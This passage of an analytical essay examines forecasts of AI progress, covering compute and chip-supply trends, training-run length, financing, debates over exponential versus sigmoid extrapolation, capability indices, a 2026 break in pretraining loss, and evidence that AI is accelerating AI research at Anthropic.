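For chips, they identified advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks and projected that production would grow by 30% to 100% a year. If each chip also gets about 1.4× faster a year, as in the past, the total computing capacity produced would grow 1.8× to 2.8× a year. The forecast has held up so far. Epoch AI reports that the capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5× a year since 2024, after a surge of about 6× in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since then, but Epoch AI found that the evidence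 for this is not statistically significant, and any slowdown may reflect a transition between chip generations.

Latency is the most distant limit. A model processes its layers in sequence, and each layer requires four matrix multiplications to make a prediction and four more to work out corrections. At 13.7 microseconds each, these eight steps take at least 110 microseconds per layer for every batch of data. Larger batches mean fewer of these delays, but past a certain size they barely improve training. Even so, the lowest estimate of this limit is four times the 5× projection for 2030.

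Epoch AI's 2025 follow-up, *AI in 2030*, again found that the trends could continue to the end of the decade. It identified the most credible causes of a break from these trends as investor sentiment, regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research.

### How long a run can last

Some of the growth in training compute comes from longer runs, but the advantage of waiting for better chips and algorithms limits how long a run should last. Suppose these improve together at a continuous rate r, and the developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A run of length T has to start T years before that date, so its effective compute is proportional to

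T × e^(−rT)

This is largest when T = 1/r. If algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware 1.35×, r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

Epoch AI gives the same figure, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Training times for the largest language models have grown 1.4× a year since 2020. At that rate they would reach the limit in May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. The limit depends heavily on algorithmic progress. If algorithms improved 10× a year, it would be under five months, and many developers would already have passed it.

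Without longer runs, growth of 5× a year would drop to about 3.6× unless developers added chips faster.

### One run's share of the world's chips

Training runs have been growing faster than the supply of chips, so each record run has to use a larger share of that supply. The share grows each year by

5 / (1.4 × 2.5) ≈ 1.4×

while runs get longer, and by 5 / 2.5 = 2× once they stop. The figure of 2.5× is for new sales. The installed stock tripled in 2025, but its growth would settle towards 2.5× if sales keep growing at that rate.

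A run the size of Grok 4 would occupy about 145,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% utilization, a little over 1% of the 11 or 12 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by mid-2025. If that share grows 1.4× a year until mid-2027 and 2× a year after that, it will reach about 14% at the start of 2030. If training compute grows 4× a year instead of 5×, the share will reach only about 5%. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could roughly halve either figure, but only once.

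These shares are for one run, and labs need chips for much else. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five labs used at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference (running finished models for users):

| Lab | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
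| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

H100-equivalents measure peak speed, usually in 8-bit arithmetic, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). The five medians add up to 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the chips in operation at 12 to 16 million, depending on how long installation takes, and OpenAI's share at 10% to 15%.

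OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference in 2025, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If a lab could devote a quarter of its chips to one run, it would need more than half of the world's AI compute by 2030 to follow the 5× path, and about a fifth to follow the 4× path, which looks much more achievable. The 4× projection of 3 × 10^29 FLOP is therefore easier to defend than the 5× projection of 7 × 10^29, unless chip production speeds up or one lab comes to dominate the industry.

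The next two years are easier to forecast than later ones, because large data centers take about two years to build and outsiders can watch the construction. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. A training run using the whole site for 8.6 months, in 8-bit arithmetic and at 40% utilization, would take about 7 × 10^28 FLOP. That is between the 4× and 5× projections for September 2028, which are 4 × 10^28 and 9 × 10^28 FLOP, so Hyperion alone could keep the trend going until then if Meta used it for nothing else.

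Inference is the main competing use for those chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing 3–4× a year, while demand is growing about 10×.

### Whether the money lasts

Labs can grow faster than the chip supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of world compute and quadruple their capacity each year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as total supply, so sustaining 4× a year would require the industry to more than double its capital spending annually. That spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product. Epoch AI concludes that such growth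 would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated the economy.

The labs' own budgets show no sign of this limit yet. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, spending on compute is growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The cloud companies that build most of the data centers are closer to it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that the combined capital spending of five of them was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so they would have to draw on savings or outside money.

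Lenders have been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centers and chips for Anthropic, which announced the program when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. But most of the lenders had a guarantee from a company other than Anthropic. The chip company Broadcom backed $30 billion of the $34.5 billion lent for chips. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the backed debt but demanded 8.5% on the unbacked debt, which also ranked lower for repayment. The case is good evidence that labs can borrow far more than their revenue when suppliers share the risk, but weaker evidence that they could do so at several times the scale.

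### Whether to extend a curve at all

A common objection to such projections is that a trend without a known cause proves nothing about the future. Every exponential eventually flattens into an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, whose early part looks just like an exponential.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, applied this objection to data from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. It found that this length had doubled every seven months since 2019. Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the 15 leading models:

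h = γ × σ(δ1 × d + δ2)

Here h is the task length, d is the release date, σ is the standard sigmoid and γ is the ceiling. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The sigmoid's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

The sigmoid's better fit is weak evidence. The sigmoid has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues chose its constants to minimize the error in hours, the same measure used to compare the fits, whereas METR had fitted the logarithm of task length. Measuring error in hours also gives nearly all the weight to the few most recent models. The fitted sigmoid had its inflection point in June 2025, and a sigmoid is at half its ceiling there, so the curve implied that task lengths would never exceed twice their June 2025 level.

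Ge and colleagues also proposed a cause, using a second model that multiplied a sigmoid for base models by one for reasoning training. They estimated that base models had passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. A series of technologies that each follow a sigmoid can look like one exponential as long as new ones keep arriving. They presented this as a demonstration that exponential forecasts are fragile, and called continued exponential growth plausible.

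In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander replied that the next model released after the analysis departed from the predicted curve. He compared the analysis to official forecasts of solar power, which predicted a leveling-off year after year while installations kept growing. He argued that anyone who expects a slowdown should say when it will come and why, and that someone with no model of the process should fall back on Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will last, on average, about as long again as it already has. If AI has been scaling for seven years, one version of the rule gives a probability of 7 / (7 + t) that it continues for another t years, which is 78% for two more years and 70% for three.

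Forecasters who expect growth in inputs to slow can meet Alexander's demand, because they can give a date and a reason. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 and that natural text will run out at about the same time. Epoch AI's figures on run length, chip supply and capital spending also support a slowdown in roughly that period. Forecasters with evidence this specific have little use for Lindy's law. The complaint about missing causes is also weak for inputs, at least until 2028, because the data centers are already under construction and the loans are signed.

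Alexander's reply is stronger for capabilities. Nobody has an independent measure of how far reasoning training can go, so Ge and colleagues had to infer the ceiling from the same curve they used to predict it. joelbkr defends extrapolation on its record, writing that people come to trust straight lines after finding them more accurate than their own guesses. That is a reason to start from the trend, but it is little help in predicting what happens when growth in the trend's inputs slows. In a model that joelbkr built with Parker Whitfill and Ben Snodin, slower compute growth substantially delays capability milestones, on the assumption that all algorithmic progress depends on compute. Even so, joelbkr now expects remarkable milestones to arrive before any slowdown takes effect. *Slowdown After 2028* warns that if they don't, the next comparable increase in scale could take 20 to 25 years.

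## Turning the trends into forecasts of AI capability

The weakest step in the method is going from compute to capability. A projected training run of 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 is useful to a forecaster only if they know what it would produce. Scaling laws give the model's loss, but no formula turns that loss into the jobs the model could do, and nobody knows how much compute human-level AI needs. Forecasters either guess a compute threshold for it from something they can measure, or extrapolate test scores instead of compute.

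### How much compute human-level AI might need

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used biology to estimate the compute needed to train transformative AI. Her central estimate was that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, which comes to about 10^24 FLOP over the thirty years (10^9 seconds) a person takes to reach full ability. The highest anchor was the computation performed by all nervous systems in evolutionary history, perhaps 10^41 FLOP. Cotra put most of her weight on anchors between these two and combined them with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050, and she moved it to about 2040 two years later. GPT-4 was trained with roughly twenty times the compute of the lowest anchor and did not match an adult, though Cotra had given that anchor little weight.

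Epoch's Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published in 2023, starts from the scaling law instead. The gap L − E between a model's loss and the lowest possible loss is also the average evidence, per token, that lets a perfect judge tell human text from the model's. To reach odds of r to 1, the judge needs about

k = ln(r) / (L − E)

tokens. With a gap of 0.01 and odds of 100 to 1, that is 460 tokens, or about a page. Barnett and Besiroglu reasoned that a model whose text passes as human over the length of a scientific paper could do the work of writing one. They chose a length, solved for the loss, and used the scaling law to find the compute. They treated the answer as an upper bound, because a model might do the work without imitating people so well.

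The difficulty is having to extrapolate the scaling law so far. If the gap shrinks as C^(−p), with p about 0.15 as in the Chinchilla fit, making it ten times smaller takes almost 5 million times as much compute. With p at 0.20, it takes 100,000 times as much. Researchers fit these exponents to training runs many orders of magnitude smaller than the ones in question.

Sevilla gave Filan a blunter answer, spreading probability roughly evenly over thresholds from 10^26 to 10^36 FLOP. Each order of magnitude (OOM) then has a 10% probability, so compute growing 5× a year, or 0.7 OOM, covers about 7 percentage points of probability annually. If the threshold is stated in effective compute, algorithmic progress of 3× a year adds another 0.48 OOM, which raises the total to about 12 points.

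For the start of 2030, the 4× projection of 3 × 10^29 FLOP gives 35% when only raw compute is counted. Five years of algorithmic progress at 3× a year, counted from the interview in late 2024, raise this to about 60%. At Ho's later guess of 10× a year, it would be nearly 90%. The choice between 4× and 5× growth in compute, which takes up much of the measuring effort, changes the answer by only three or four percentage points.

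The percentages also need updating as new models fail to meet the threshold. On the 5× path, effective compute would have reached about 10^28.7 by December 2026. If no model has met the threshold by then, the remaining probability is spread over 7.3 orders of magnitude, and the chance of reaching the threshold in the next year is 16% rather than 12%. These percentages depend on the uniform spread, and the main argument for it is that nobody has good grounds for a narrower one.

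### What growth in compute missed in 2024

Test scores avoid the threshold problem, at the price of a scale without natural units. Epoch AI's single score for general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines many benchmarks. Indices of this kind assume that a model's chance of success on a test item is

σ(a × (θ − b))

where σ is again the sigmoid, θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply success rises with ability. Fitting all the models and tests together makes it possible to compare models that never took the same tests. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

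According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024. Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The best models without such training had improved by 6 points a year. Extending that older trend from Gemini 1.5 Pro's score of 132.7 in September 2024 gives a forecast of about 143 for June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, a level the older trend would not have reached until late 2029.

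This could not have been predicted from training compute. Epoch's researchers estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Yet GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-4.5 only 137.6, a difference equal to two years of progress at the earlier rate. Their explanation was that reinforcement learning had been such a small part of training that OpenAI could multiply it with little extra compute, and a smaller base model let the company do so quickly. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold adds only 9% to a run's compute if it starts at 1% of the total, but makes the whole run 5.5 times larger if it starts at half. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will slow for this reason when reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute.

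That essay is about METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, which has also started growing faster. The doubling time fell from 7 months to about 3.5 months for recent models, which raised growth from 3.3× a year to roughly 10×.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the acceleration was real by fitting eight curves to four measures of capability and checking how well each curve predicted later models. On three measures (ECI, METR's task lengths and a mathematics index), the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models that started higher and was two to three times as steep. A single line did best on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. WeirdML had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so the test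 could easily have missed a break in the trend.

The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. Nobody has shown a similar speedup for work that is hard to grade. The cause isn't quite settled. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the ECI break to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and the break in task lengths to October. Around the same time, models also began to use more compute when answering, and the effect of this cannot be separated from that of the new training in the data.

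### The 2026 break in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on held-out text from the company's own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), writing for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times faster. On those lines, loss fell more in the nine months after the break than in the three or more years before it. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times.

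A steady rise in compute should have had the opposite effect. Under a scaling law, when compute grows at a constant rate, the remaining gap shrinks by a constant percentage each year, so loss falls by less each year.

One explanation is that AI has begun to speed up pretraining research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, offered a more mundane one and criticized METR for leaving it out. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and then used computing capacity it had previously been unable to use. gw did not claim to know that this was true, but considered it the hypothesis that other explanations had to beat.

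The arithmetic supports gw. At a given gap, the speed at which loss falls is proportional to the logarithm of the growth factor in effective compute, so making loss fall seven times faster requires raising the old growth factor to the seventh power. If OpenAI's effective compute had been growing at the 14× a year estimated for the frontier, it would now have to grow by a factor of about 100 million a year, which is not credible. If it had been growing at only 1.5× a year, the new rate would be about 17×, a little above the frontier estimate. This calculation assumes that the scaling exponent has not changed. Training on more code could also have lowered the loss, since the test consists of code.

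The measurements are open to some doubt. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact and that OpenAI concedes the test set is small. The figures also may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. Mowshowitz doubts that an artifact explains the curve, and a token change that came with GPT-4o in 2024 is unlikely to explain a break in 2026.

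Anthropic's loss curve followed on December 4, in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR thought that Anthropic's loss had also fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so their loss levels are not comparable, but the shapes of the curves are consistent with OpenAI having had more catching up to do.

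Two capability indices, ECI and METR's own MCI, show no matching change in slope in early 2026, though Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were getting harder to measure. Three of the same researchers proposed a reason in a METR note on December 5. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and neither index limits how much a model writes before answering. A lab can therefore raise its scores by improving either the base model or its use of long reasoning, and OpenAI's models have shifted between the two over time. Techkoll points out that METR offers this explanation as a hypothesis and reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

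There is good evidence that pretraining loss and capability scores can diverge. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 are also close in loss but 21 ECI points apart. The 2024 break did not appear in OpenAI's loss, and the 2026 break has so far not appeared in ECI, so someone extrapolating only one of these series would have missed one of the breaks.

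### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If AI accelerates research, past growth rates become a poor guide to future progress, because progress then speeds up further progress. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave the evaluators access to internal data and staff. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

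The public part relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around the 1.9 estimate, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. METR gave little weight to informal staff polls with answers as high as 12×. AI systems had not yet carried out major model-training tasks on their own.

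The blogger nostalgebraist objects in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, that the 2024 break in the industry's frontier came from OpenAI's trend, whose slope roughly doubled when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's trend shows no such change in 2024, but its slope doubled in late 2025. Each lab has therefore sped up once, by about 2×, and Anthropic's speed-up may be due to a later start on large-scale reasoning training. Nobody attributed the first break to coding agents, because agents were too weak then.

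This would also explain how METR can find an acceleration at Anthropic while the industry-wide ECI stays on trend, because a lab that was behind can speed up without changing the industry-wide trend until it takes the lead. Public data are too sparse to show which explanation is right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that the released models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old rate, and that only Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. If the cause is a late switch to reasoning training, Anthropic should continue on a new straight line, but if AI is increasingly doing the research itself, the line should keep curving upwards.

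### From growth rates to dates

Epoch's 2025 GATE model includes the feedback in a model of the economy. Investment buys chips and research, which raise effective compute. More effective compute automates more of the tasks in the economy, and the extra output pays for further investment. GATE is useful for seeing how the parts interact, but its users have to supply their own estimate of how much effective compute it would take to automate everything, so the threshold problem remains.

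The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has tried to estimate that number from METR's task lengths. Its 2025 forecast gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times form a geometric series, so if the first doubling takes four months, infinitely many doublings take 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months in total. The blogger titotal objected in 2025 that such a curve leads to superhuman coders within a few years almost regardless of how capable today's models are, and that it fitted the historical data poorly.

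The group's later AI Futures Model forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. The change came partly from data, including faster measured doublings of task length, and partly from judgment. Kokotajlo was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, so he lowered the length of task that an automated coder must complete, with 80% reliability, from three years to one. If task length doubles every four months, that alone brings the date forward by about six months.

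By August the group had become dissatisfied with this approach. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does. They preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor u by which AI speeds up engineers at the leading labs, by estimating how quickly u − 1 doubles. Uplift is closer to what they want to forecast, but estimates of it depend heavily on engineers' reports of their own productivity. In February Thomas Kwa had built a version of the AI Futures Model with only eight parameters, which predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*.

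Then came METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called it the biggest single influence on their new forecasts. They combined a speed-up of about 1.9× with the 80% share that METR attributed to AI:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up that large by November 2026. Unless someone deliberately slows development, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the best human ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

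| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending recent gains in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extending uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7× speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use data from the same lab over the same few months. The last method discards nearly all of the model's simulated futures and relies on the rest, which is risky when the evidence has just shown that the model was probably wrong somewhere. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and reached no firm conclusion. METR's own range of 1.3 to 3 would put AI's contribution between about 1.2× and 2.6×, and if nostalgebraist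 is right about late reasoning training, the low end is more likely. The update is a reasonable response to a surprise, but its dates are more uncertain than the table suggests.

### Opposite conclusions from the same data

People who share the same measurements can still make forecasts that differ by decades. On the 5× path with 3× algorithmic progress, effective compute would pass 10^30 FLOP in early 2028. If compute growth slowed to 2× a year in 2030, effective compute would not pass 10^36 FLOP until about 2035 to 2037. Both amounts of compute lie within Sevilla's spread, and neither date includes the time companies need to put a new ability to use.

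In 2025, Ege Erdil argued for long timelines, expecting the full automation of remote work to take about two decades. He gave more weight to trends in AI's revenue than to benchmarks, and expected growth in compute to slow when spending reached the limits of what the economy could fund. He also doubted that AI could greatly accelerate its own development without much more compute for experiments. In a forecast to 2040 made the same year from much the same data, Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch expected far-reaching change sooner.

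Sevilla and Edelman's forecast, which covered about fifteen years, mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. It was proved with AI in November 2026, within the first two years of that period. This supports expecting rapid gains in mathematics. It is weaker evidence against Erdil, because he had argued that abstract reasoning is easier for AI than the everyday competence most jobs require, and because proofs are among the easiest kinds of intellectual work to check.

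METR's finding is a more serious problem for Erdil, because progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute. But training compute doesn't include compute for experiments, and Anthropic's total spending on compute has been growing 4× a year. Erdil's main prediction is about how long it will take to automate ordinary remote work, and most of the two decades it covers are still ahead.
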